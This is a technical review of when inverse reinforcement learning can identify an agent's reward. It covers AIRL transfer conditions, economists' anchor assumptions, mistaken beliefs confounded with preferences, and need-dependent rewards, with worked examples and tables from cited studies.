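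The first of the company-car firms shows why each action's outcome must be certain. Drivers there have a 25% chance of a sound car whatever they do, so their choices reveal nothing about a reward that depends only on the car's condition. Yet the firm is decomposable, because either condition can follow either condition. If outcomes were certain, a state could lead to two different next states only through different actions, and the driver's choice between those actions would be informative. Random outcomes are not a problem if the actions differ enough in their effects, which is probably why the method succeeded on randomly generated problems.

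Later papers tried to replace decomposability with a condition that is easier to check. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that AIRL still fails in some decomposable environments, and proposes a test based on the rank of P − I, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) states that AIRL identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if this rank is one less than the number of states.

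Zhang and colleagues then use random matrix theory, the study of large tables filled with random numbers, to examine how often large environments meet the rank condition. If every row of P is drawn at random, the probability that the condition holds by a comfortable margin approaches 1 as the number of states grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result. They conclude that when rewards learned by AIRL transfer badly, the cause is the training, not the method.

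But the rank condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for identification. The first firm satisfies it even though its reward is not identified. The rows of P − I are (−0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, −0.25), so the matrix has rank 1 with two states. Suppose instead that an agent can stay in a hall or move permanently into one of two rooms. This environment fails the condition, although the agent's choices would reveal all three state rewards up to a constant. The proof is wrong because it averages over the expert's actions, and the information about the reward lies in the comparison between them.

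The experiments in the same paper are more useful. Zhang and colleagues ran three transfer tests with mazes and two with simulated ants, one with disabled legs and the other with legs twice the normal length. AIRL's rewards worked almost as well as the true reward in the new environments when the source training used only fresh data from the current policy and the target training reused data from earlier policies. When the source training also reused earlier data, the rewards transferred poorly. At least some of AIRL's failures therefore seem to come from unstable training.

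### Fixing the reward of one action

Rawat and Rust point out that economic applications rarely meet AIRL's conditions, because people's payoffs usually depend on what they do. The car household fits the state-only assumption very badly. If replacing a car cost nothing, as the assumption implies, a household that replaces 69% of its worn cars would also replace 54% of its sound ones, since a replacement is certain to be sound next year, but this household replaces only 3% of them. An analyst would at least notice the mismatch, because with n states and k actions, a state-only reward leaves n(k − 2) + 1 observed frequencies to check the assumption.

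Economists more often use an anchor: they fix the reward of one action in every state. The approach goes back to Hotz and Miller (1993) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), whose theorem Kang calls the classical identification result. If a₀ is the anchor action, the softmax formula gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ × (average of V(s′) after a₀) − λ log π(a₀ | s)

There is one such equation for each state, and the only unknowns are the values V, one per state. Because the discount factor is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. V and the observed frequencies then determine the rewards of all the other actions.

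The anchor leaves n(k − 1) unknown rewards, which equals the number of independent frequencies in the policy. Calculating those rewards uses every frequency, so none is left to check the anchor. Whatever values the analyst assumes for the anchor, the resulting reward fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

Suppose one analyst sets the reward for replacing a car to 0 and another sets the reward for keeping a car to 0. Both might call this a convention. The table shows the reward each analyst infers from the household's behaviour at home, and what that reward predicts for the coast, where sound cars wear out three times as often.

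| | Keep sound | Replace sound | Keep worn | Replace worn | Worn cars replaced at home | Worn cars replaced on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 69% | 49% |
| Replacing set to 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 69% | 49% |
| Keeping set to 0 | 0 | −2.71 | 0 | 4.43 | 69% | 85% |

The first analyst's anchor is wrong by 4 in both states, which adds 4 to every reward and changes no decision. The second analyst's anchor is right for a sound car but wrong by 2 for a worn one. The inferred reward then implies that the household enjoys trading in worn cars, and it predicts more replacements on the coast, although there will actually be fewer.

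An error of 2 in the anchor produces an error of more than 8 in the reward for replacing a worn car. This happens because the equation for V adds up the anchor's error, with discounting, over every year in which an agent that always took the anchor action would encounter it. A household that kept a worn car forever would encounter an error of 2 every year, and with a discount factor of 0.9 these errors add up to 20.

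Replacement is a safer anchor because it leads immediately to a sound car. If dealers paid 1 more for a sound trade-in, the first analyst's anchor would no longer be wrong by the same amount in both states, but the inferred difference in value between a sound car and a worn one would be off by only 1, compared with about 7 for the second analyst.

### Conventions and assumptions

In a one-off choice, setting one option's reward to zero is just a convention, because adding the same number to every option leaves the choice unchanged. When decisions follow one another, adding a positive number to every option in one state makes that state more attractive to reach, which affects earlier decisions. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) describes the usual practice of setting one option to zero in dynamic choice models as "famously not free".

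Gao starts from sets of parameter values that are indistinguishable under a model. A true normalisation picks one member of each set as a label, so it adds no information. A quantity is identified only if it is the same for every member of the set. If it varies, any single number an analyst reports for it depends on the choice of label. The replacement rate on the coast varies within the set, so the second analyst's 85% is a result of the anchor. An analyst can defend such a forecast only by arguing that the anchor is true, which is unnecessary for predictions that are the same under every anchor.

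Even the first analyst's anchor distorts the answers to some questions. Moving to the coast lowers the value of owning a sound car by 5.9 whether replacing is worth −4 or 0, but that loss is 112% of the original value if replacing is worth −4 and 17% if it is worth 0. Gao compares such percentages to calling a rise from 1°C to 11°C a 1,000% increase in temperature, when it is 3.6% on the Kelvin scale.

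An analyst can also assume something other than the reward of a single action. Rawat and Rust mention a proposal by van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in which the analyst knows a policy whose average reward is zero in every state. More commonly, economists write the reward as a formula with a few unknown coefficients, such as a price and a yearly repair cost. If the formula has fewer coefficients than there are observed frequencies, a poor fit can reveal that the formula is wrong, whereas it can never reveal a wrong anchor.

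### Readers who can stop

The best anchors come from knowledge of the situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), who wanted to know how much readers enjoy each chapter and how much they read on for the sake of later ones. Lee and colleagues kept AIRL's split between a reward term and a shaping term but let the reward depend on the action. To make the split unique, they assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on.

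Under this assumption, and with a temperature of 1, the value of reaching a chapter is minus the log of the share of readers who stop there. It is 2.3 if 10% stop and 4.6 if 1% stop. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and 10% of readers stop at a certain chapter. If 10% also stop at the next chapter, the reward for reading the first is 0.12. If only 1% stop at the next, the reward is −1.95, because readers put up with a weak chapter to get to a strong one. The anchor lets us distinguish the two cases, even though readers behave the same way at the first chapter in both.

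Lee and colleagues used the text of the episodes as the state and then simulated different prices. Making weaker episodes free helped keep the readers who were most willing to pay, and could increase later purchases. In the simulations, charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free raised revenue.

Like replacing a car, stopping is a good anchor because an error in its assumed reward doesn't build up. If the true reward for stopping at a cliffhanger is 1 lower than assumed, the value of having reached that chapter is off by 1, not 10. But the model also gives readers who stop no future reward, because it assumes they never come back. This is wrong for readers who put a story aside until it becomes free, and a study of pricing is likely to include many of them.

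### Learning what environments have in common

Roboticists often don't know the reward of any action or which features of the state matter. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, try to learn the relevant features. They give the example of ants with different legs disabled, which move their legs very differently but their torsos in much the same way. A reward based on the torso should therefore carry over from one ant to another.

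One method takes demonstrations from two source environments. A single neural network compresses states from both into short descriptions, and a separate network for each environment reconstructs the original states from them. This encourages the descriptions to capture what the environments share. A classifier then learns to distinguish the expert from the learner using only these descriptions, and its output guides the training of the reward. The method still needs a second environment, because it learns what is shared by training on both.

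The table shows the true reward that new policies collected in a third environment, for the ant and the half-cheetah, a running robot. The competing methods include f-IRL, which infers a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, and I2L, which imitates the expert's states while allowing for changed dynamics.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 167 | 57 |
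| AIRL | 2,684 | 947 |
| f-IRL | 3,582 | 1,598 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 |
| Gui and Doshi | 4,746 | 2,918 |
| Expert | 7,590 | 5,554 |

In absolute terms, Gui and Doshi's method did at least as well in the target environments as in the source environments, as they stress. But the targets were easier, as the experts' scores show, and the method collected a smaller share of the expert's reward there. The learned ant's share fell from 82% and 89% in the two source environments to 53% in the target, and the half-cheetah's fell from 87% and 79% to 63%. Poor transfer does not fully explain AIRL's low score, since its ants had collected only 58% and 43% of the expert's reward in the source environments.

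In another test, a robot arm learned from demonstrations of feeding a person and then had to scratch an itch. The new policy scored −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2 and ahead of I2L's −10.1. But the simulator also gave the true reward whenever an attempt ended in success or failure, so the learned reward did not have to describe the whole task. The learned and true rewards had a correlation of 0.86, which is more direct evidence about the learned reward than any score, but it comes from a single environment.

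### Separating the goal from the dynamics

A single shared description is less useful when the goal changes as well as the dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) therefore learns two descriptions of each state, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. The target environment combines dynamics and a goal that have each appeared in the demonstrations, but never together.

Training brings the dynamics descriptions of two expert states close together if the states share the same dynamics and phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running, even if their goals differ. It treats the goal descriptions in the same way. The reward for a new state measures its similarity to the average expert state with the same dynamics, plus its similarity to the average expert state with the same goal. The environment has to supply labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase.

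Gui and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, scaling scores so that the expert's return was 1. On new combinations of goal and dynamics, ConTraIRL scored between 0.93 and 0.97, while the 2025 method scored between 0.50 and 0.57. Both methods scored at least 0.96 when only the dynamics changed, so the gain comes from separating the goal from the dynamics. On assistive tasks with new combinations of goal and obstacles, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts and the best competing method in 31%.

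Besides the source demonstrations, these scores depended on a random 20% of the states from one expert's trajectory in the target environment. The next table shows how the half-cheetah results changed when Gui and colleagues supplied fewer of these target states. PCIL bases its reward on similarity to the expert's behaviour, and SFM matches features of the expert's states directly.

| Share of target expert's states | ConTraIRL | PCIL | SFM | 2025 method |
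|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Every method failed without states from the target expert. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without such examples is outside the scope of their work, but an analyst who wants to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet has none.

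The scores are weak evidence that ConTraIRL has identified what the expert wants, because SFM scored 0.90 with the same examples without learning an explicit reward. ConTraIRL's reward also takes the label for the dynamics as an input, so it can give the same state different rewards in different environments. The accompanying theory guarantees that the new policy will match the expert's average descriptions if the separation is perfect and some policy can match both averages at once. In practice the separation was only partial, because a simple classifier could predict the goal from the dynamics description 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

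Even a high score without target examples would show only that a reward works for the kind of change tested. In the two-room house, a reward for arriving in room X would pass every test in which a builder rearranged the doors, but fail for a less patient agent. To test identification, an experimenter could compare the learned reward with the true one after removing any added constant, or choose target environments in which the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different behaviour.

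## How do the agent's beliefs alter the reward that is inferred?

An agent chooses actions based on what it thinks they will lead to. The methods described so far replace those beliefs with the true transition law, which the observer estimates from records. If the agent is wrong about its environment, the observer has to explain the agent's mistaken choices as deliberate, so the inferred reward includes a preference the agent does not have.

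### How a mistake becomes a preference

Suppose visitors to a town want bread, which is worth 1 to them, and have time to try only one shop. Their guidebook says that shop A has bread with probability 0.9 and shop B with probability 0.5. The guidebook is right about B, but A's true figure is 0.2. At temperature 1, and with no discounting over such a short trip, a visitor goes to A with probability

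exp(0.9)/(exp(0.9) + exp(0.5)) = 0.599

An observer who knows the true figures would expect people who only want bread to choose A 42.6% of the time. To explain the 59.9%, the observer has to conclude that visitors like shop A and that going there is worth 0.7 in itself, since 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

After a new edition of the guidebook corrects the figure, visitors choose A with probability 0.426. The stored reward still predicts 0.599, because the observer was already using the true figure. A machine that shopped for the visitors and always took the option with the highest stored reward would go to A every time and find bread on 20% of its trips instead of 50%.

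If the observer assumes that the visitors have no liking for the shops themselves, the only unknown is the value of bread, w, which must satisfy 0.2w − 0.5w = 0.4. The solution, w ≈ −1.33, is even stranger, because the visitors now seem to dislike bread and to choose A because it is usually sold out.

The general case works the same way. Let P be the true transition law and B the agent's *subjective transition law*, meaning what it believes its actions will lead to. The agent evaluates its actions with B:

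Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) under B)

An observer who subtracts the value of the future using P instead is left with

r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) under B − average of V(s′) under P)

or, more briefly, r + γ(B − P)V. Behaviour doesn't determine V, so the observer may arrive at any shaped version of this reward, but shaping cannot in general remove the error. In the bread example, V is 1 with bread and 0 without it, and the error for shop A is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

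By the formula, confusing two states of equal value has no effect on the inferred reward, but a small mistake about a large stake can change it a lot. If a driver overestimates the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and an accident would reduce value by 500, the inferred reward for that trip is too low by 4.5 at a discount factor of 0.9. When an agent makes a single choice, mistakes that affect all options equally don't change it. If the guidebook had overrated both shops by 0.4, visitors would have made the same choices as well-informed visitors.

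Observing the agent in a second environment can make the error worse. Suppose the car household moves to the coast without realising that cars wear out three times as fast there, so it still replaces 3% of its sound cars and 69% of its worn ones. An analyst who assumes the household knows the true rate, and combines its behaviour in the two places as described earlier, will find that only one reward fits, up to a constant. Under that reward, the household doesn't care whether it will own a sound or a worn car next year, because otherwise the faster wear would have changed its behaviour. The inferred reward for replacing a worn car is 0.79 higher than for keeping it, when the true reward is 2 lower.

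This inferred reward is the log of the policy, so it predicts that the household will keep replacing 69% of its worn cars on the coast indefinitely. Once the household notices the rust, it will in fact replace 49%.

An analyst who treats the agent's beliefs as unknown has many more quantities to infer. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 unknowns and the subjective transition law has 450, while the policy supplies only 40 independent action frequencies. If the agent's beliefs can differ between environments, each new environment adds 450 more unknowns but only 40 more frequencies.

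### Rational expectations

Most methods avoid this by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that B equals P. The error term is then zero, and an analyst can learn the agent's beliefs by counting how often each state follows each action. Rawat and Rust call this a "strong identifying assumption" and add that model-free methods, which never estimate a transition law, make it implicitly. These methods use the recorded next states in their equations as if the agent had expected them at the recorded frequencies.

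In the earlier example of serial fiction, 10% of readers stopped at one chapter and 10% at the next, from which we inferred a mildly positive reward of 0.12 for the first. But perhaps readers expected the next chapter to be so good that only 1% would stop there. In that case the true reward for the first chapter would be −1.95, and readers put up with it because they wrongly expected something better. A publisher who relied on the inferred reward would commission more chapters like it.

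If the reward is unrestricted, no amount of behaviour can refute rational expectations, because some reward fits the policy perfectly under any beliefs. Using the log of the policy as the reward even fits under all beliefs, since it gives the future zero value. Behaviour can reveal that the assumption of rational expectations is wrong only if the reward is restricted, as when the bread buyers appeared to dislike bread.

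The assumption is most believable for people who have made the same decision many times and seen the results quickly, and least believable for people who are new to an environment, which is often where someone wants to reuse the reward. This matters less for a machine that acts on people's behalf, because it can plan with the true transition law of the target environment and needs only their beliefs in the source. Forecasting what people will do themselves also requires their beliefs in the target.

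### Probability times utility

Decision theorists met the same difficulty in choices between bets, which involve no planning. Expected utility theory calculates an option's value by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of the outcome in that state, then adding the results. If the utility of an outcome may depend on the state, choices determine only the product of probability and utility.

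Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a contract that pays 100 if the harvest fails and one that pays 300 if it succeeds, and assume that utility is proportional to money in each state. The farmer may think the harvest has a 75% chance of failing and value money equally in both states, or think it has a 25% chance of failing and value money nine times as much after a failed harvest. No choice between contracts of this kind can distinguish the two explanations.

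Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability selects the first explanation by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Like an economist's anchor, this assumption cannot be tested using the agent's choices. It is hard to defend for states such as illness or a ruined harvest, which change what money can do for a person.

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for the missing information in decisions where people can influence which state occurs, such as how much to spend on irrigation. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding hypothetical choices in which the probabilities are given. If the farmer is asked to suppose a 50% chance of failure, the payments that make the two contracts equally attractive reveal the relative value of money. These payments are 100 and 100 under the first explanation, and 100 and 900 under the second. The farmer's actual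 belief can then be inferred from the original choice. This works only if people can set aside their own beliefs when they answer, which may be difficult for a farmer who has just checked the weather.

### Inferring what someone was looking for

People infer beliefs and desires together from others' behaviour. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) call this problem "fundamentally ill-posed" because many combinations of beliefs and desires explain the same behaviour. They model how people solve it anyway.

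In one study, participants watched an animated student walk across a campus to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. From the office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it in the far spot, although the Mexican truck never appeared.

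The model treats the student as a planner who sees only part of the environment and assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of trucks. To help separate belief from desire, it assumes that the student updates these probabilities correctly on seeing a parking spot, that each step reduces the reward by a fixed amount, and that the student's desires stay the same throughout the walk.

The first assumption is especially useful at the corner. From there the student can see the far spot, so the observer knows what the student believes, and turning back shows only that the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese. That leaves the Mexican truck as the explanation for the detour. But the detour depends on the probability the student gives to finding that truck multiplied by how much more the student values it, and the observer can't separate the two. If the detour takes 10 extra steps, a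 50% chance of finding a truck worth 20 more justifies it just as well as a 10% chance of finding one worth 100 more. How much the model attributes to belief and how much to desire therefore depends on its prior, which treats all levels of both as about equally likely.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used 73 scenarios, up from 54 in the earlier analysis. Both studies had 16 participants. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and the participants' average ratings.

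| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true amounts to assuming rational expectations. The model with this assumption did badly on desires as well as beliefs, as the formula would suggest, because a student who knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have had no reason to look for it.

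The model based on movement cues gives weights to cues such as whether the student walks towards a truck. It matched people's judgements of beliefs about as well as the full model, but Baker and colleagues fitted its five weights to the belief ratings to get this match, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The correlations measure only how well a model agrees with human observers. The animated student has no beliefs, so the study could not test whether the observers or the model were right.

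In a second experiment in 2017, participants were told which food carts the walker preferred and had to work out from the walker's path where the carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version that assumed the walker's beliefs were true.

Later work on the same kind of problem sometimes leaves out false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Only the observer lacks information, so it tries every combination of goal and initial state and gives more weight to those that make the agent's actions likely. Assuming perfect knowledge makes the calculation much simpler, but the observer can no longer explain a walk to an empty parking spot as the result of a false belief.

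### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) try to estimate both the reward and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics from recorded behaviour. Their model has separate parameters for the reward, the beliefs and the true dynamics, and they look for the parameters that make the whole record most likely. The reward and the beliefs determine how likely the recorded actions are, and the true dynamics determine how likely the recorded transitions are.

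The analyst separates belief from reward here by choosing a form for each. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the beliefs must follow a formula with a limited number of parameters. In the bread example, an analyst who allowed no feature for "being at shop A" could attribute the visitors' choices to their beliefs. If the reward included that feature, the analyst could not tell whether the choices came from the visitors' beliefs or from the reward of being at shop A.

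Herman and colleagues report more accurate rewards and transition models, from fewer demonstrations, on an artificial decision problem and a transfer task. Their approach can also use an expert's actions to learn about transitions that nobody has observed. For example, if a driver always avoids a certain road, the road is probably slow. But this inference requires an assumption about how the driver's beliefs relate to the truth, since the choice is direct evidence only of those beliefs.

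In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate the reward and the expert's beliefs together, using a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions are likely. The analyst chooses how strong the prior is. At full strength it comes close to imposing rational expectations wherever there are data, and at zero strength it does not constrain the beliefs.

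Without the prior, they explain, the fitting procedure can account for an expert's action by assigning it a higher reward or by assigning the expert more optimistic beliefs about its consequences. In the bread example, the liking for shop A and the believed probability of finding bread there only have to add up to 0.9. A liking of 0 with a belief of 0.9 fits as well as a liking of 0.7 with a belief of 0.2, or any combination in between. A strong prior moves the estimated belief towards 0.2. This improves the estimate if the expert is well informed, but for these visitors it again produces a liking for A that they don't have. Wei and colleagues say only that the prior reduces the ambiguity "to some extent".

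They were mainly interested in robots that have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. With a strong prior, the fitted beliefs match the data where there are any, and elsewhere the method chooses the dynamics that are worst for the learner. The learner therefore avoids situations that the recordings don't cover, which makes its policy more robust. On simulated robots, it outperformed the leading methods for learning from fixed recordings. But the fitted beliefs about unrecorded situations are weak evidence of what the expert believed, because their pessimism comes from the method.

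Neuroscientists also want to know what an animal thinks while it forages. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) assumes that a forager acts optimally given its own, possibly wrong, understanding of the task. It describes that understanding and the rewards with a few parameters. The method recovered both in simulations, but the simulated foragers followed the assumed model, which real animals may not do.

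### Learning the beliefs first

A more direct way to separate beliefs from rewards is to infer people's beliefs from tasks where the reward is known, then use those beliefs on tasks where it isn't. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this for people operating machines. They assume that many apparent errors are sensible actions given a mistaken belief about how the controls work. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they may brake too late even though they want to stop in time.

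The method looks for beliefs about the transition dynamics that make the recorded actions likely under the known rewards. It requires the action values to satisfy the Bellman equation, with the believed dynamics in place of the true ones. To separate the effects of beliefs from those of rewards, it assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same from task to task. That seems reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it awkward, but less so for a beginner who is learning quickly.

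Behaviour in a single task doesn't determine the agent's beliefs, even if the reward is known. Someone steering towards a target might believe that every action leads straight to it, and that belief would explain any action they took. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain the behaviour in all of them. The number of tasks needed depends on how freely the beliefs can vary. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, unrestricted beliefs consist of 39,600 numbers, and each task supplies 300 independent frequencies. By that count, the observer would need at least 132 tasks.

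Reddy and colleagues therefore also tried assuming that people expect each control to do something that some control really does, so a person may confuse left with right but won't expect to move through a wall. On the same grid, this assumption reduces the unknowns to 1,200, and four tasks could be enough. Both the assumption and the additional tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate in simulations.

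In a simulated grid world, they then compared two ways of inferring an unknown reward from a user with mistaken beliefs. A standard method learned the wrong reward when it assumed the user's beliefs were true, but learned accurate rewards when it used the beliefs inferred from earlier tasks. They note that their algorithm could in principle learn the beliefs without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to find.

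They also tested the approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. A program then used those beliefs to work out where a player expected the craft to go next, and chose the action that would really take it there.

This kind of help doesn't require a reward, because the program corrects one step at a time. It can fix a player's misunderstanding of the controls, but it would not help the visitors looking for bread, who know how to reach shop A. Taking them there would carry out their mistaken plan.

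### Tennis players and their serves

Hardly anyone would dispute that a professional tennis server wants to win the game. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) sets the server's reward at 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it, and infers the server's beliefs from whether the server aims each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The relevant beliefs are how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

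The inference relies on players varying their serves. If a server wants to win and chooses almost without error, serving in several directions makes sense only if they all seem equally good to the server. Anderson and colleagues first estimated the true chances from match records and found that these often differ widely between directions. They then looked for beliefs under which the observed serving would be close to optimal. The table shows results for five pairs of players. The inferred beliefs come from a model in which the server plans for the whole game, and the last column assumes that the receiver doesn't adapt.

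| Server and receiver | Service games won | Chance of winning under the inferred beliefs | Chance of winning with the best serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 88% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |

For most pairs, the inferred beliefs are too pessimistic to be plausible. Murray, for example, won 72% of his service games against Djokovic, but the inferred beliefs put his chance at 58%. Statistical tests rejected the model for nearly every pair. A model in which the server plans only to the end of the current point usually fitted better, with less distorted beliefs.

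Anderson and colleagues calculated that a server with accurate beliefs who planned only one point ahead would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game. Nadal, for example, would win 92% of his service games against Djokovic either way. The researchers conclude that wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths hurt players' results much more than any inability to plan.

Small mistakes can have a large effect on the result of a game because a game consists of many points. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises their chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

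Other researchers doubt there is much of a mistake to explain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves from about 3,000 matches. They found that men's win rates were very close to what game theory predicts for players who choose their serves optimally, and that higher-ranked players came closer. Women's win rates fitted the prediction somewhat less well.

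The disagreement depends largely on whether the analysis includes what Anderson and colleagues call muscle memory, the possibility that where earlier serves went affects how well the next one works. Their test found unequal chances of winning the point for nine of ten pairs of players when they included it, but for only two when they left it out. Yet the evidence for muscle memory is weak, since the records for eight of the ten pairs were consistent with it having no effect on the chances of winning a point.

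Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be noise in the estimated probabilities. To check this, they tested their best serving strategy against 500 random variations of the estimates, and it still beat the players' own. But the variations were centred on the estimates used to find that strategy, so the test may not remove all the bias. Even when the reward is known, an inferred belief can be no more reliable than the analyst's estimates of the true probabilities.

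## How do hunger, thirst and other needs alter the reward that is inferred?

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, water to a thirsty one and warmth to a cold one. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* uses the term alliesthesia for this effect. An observer may record where an animal goes and what it does, but not what its body lacks. If the animal seeks out food in the morning and ignores the same food in the evening, the reward itself will seem to have changed, because the two situations look identical to the observer.

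### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for how needs enter the reward. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has an ideal level called the *set point*. The *drive* D measures how far the present level is from the set point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

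reward = D(level before) − D(level after)

Suppose a rat's set point for energy is 10, the drive is the squared distance from it, and a piece of food adds 2 units. At level 4 the food is worth 6² − 4² = 20. At level 8 it is worth 2² − 0² = 4, and at level 10 it is worth 0² − 2² = −4, because eating takes the rat past its set point. The last column of the table shows how often the rat eats if the alternative is worth 0, the temperature is 10 and only the immediate reward matters.

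| Energy level | Reward for eating | Share of food eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 60% |
| 10 | −4 | 40% |

An analyst who watches only the hungry rat infers a reward of 20 and predicts that a sated rat will also eat 88% of the time. An analyst who pools equal numbers of choices from levels 4 and 10 sees the rat eat 64% of the time and infers a reward of 5.8, which is wrong at both levels.

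The reward for food can change even when hunger stays the same. For several needs at once, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root, with n greater than m and m greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, a single need gives the squared distance as before. But if the rat at level 4 is also 6 units short of water, the reward for the food falls from 20 to 11.5. This fits evidence that needs compete, such as the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

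Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its discounted total distance from the set point. Splitting the reward into two parts shows why:

D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is potential shaping, with the negative of the drive as the potential, so it does not affect behaviour. The rest is a penalty at each step for being in need. An observer therefore cannot tell whether an animal enjoys relief or dislikes deprivation.

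The two explanations make different predictions if the discount factor changes. The penalty is a tenth of the drive at a discount factor of 0.9 and half of it at 0.5. If the animal gets its reward from relief, an analyst who infers the penalty at 0.9 and reuses it at 0.5 will give hunger a fifth of the weight it should have. Without discounting the penalty disappears, and Keramati and Gutkin point out that such an animal would have no reason to avoid dangerous deprivation, since it could always make up the loss later.

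### Worms that had gone hungry

*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) compared fed and starved roundworms (*C. elegans*). Worms raised at a constant temperature with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while worms raised there without food avoid it. The researchers raised worms at 20°C and placed 80 to 150 at a time on one of three plates, whose temperatures were centred on 17, 20 and 23°C and rose by 6 degrees from one side to the other. They tracked individual worms for an hour.

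A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so the model's state consists of the temperature and its rate of change. In the model, a worm tends to carry on as it was, with some random variation, and incurs a penalty for steering towards states it values more. If this account of uncontrolled movement is correct and the reward depends only on the state, the tracks determine the reward. A different account would give a different reward from the same tracks.

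For fed worms, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C, and at other temperatures they favoured changes towards 20°C. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it and depended little on whether the temperature was rising or falling. A reward inferred from fed worms would therefore wrongly predict that starved worms move towards 20°C, which they try to leave.

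But hunger may not be the cause. The starved worms had gone without food at 20°C, so they differed from the fed worms in both what they needed and what they had learned about that temperature. They may have avoided it because they expected to find no food there, which would be a change in belief. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the fed worms steered towards 20°C because they had learned to associate it with food. An experimenter could separate the two causes by raising worms with food at 20°C and then starving them at another temperature.

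### A salty taste that rats had learned to avoid

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment that changed a need in rats without giving them a chance to learn anything new about the reward. The experimenters trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever appeared before a squirt into the mouth of salt solution three times as salty as seawater. Another appeared before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings of levers with solutions, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

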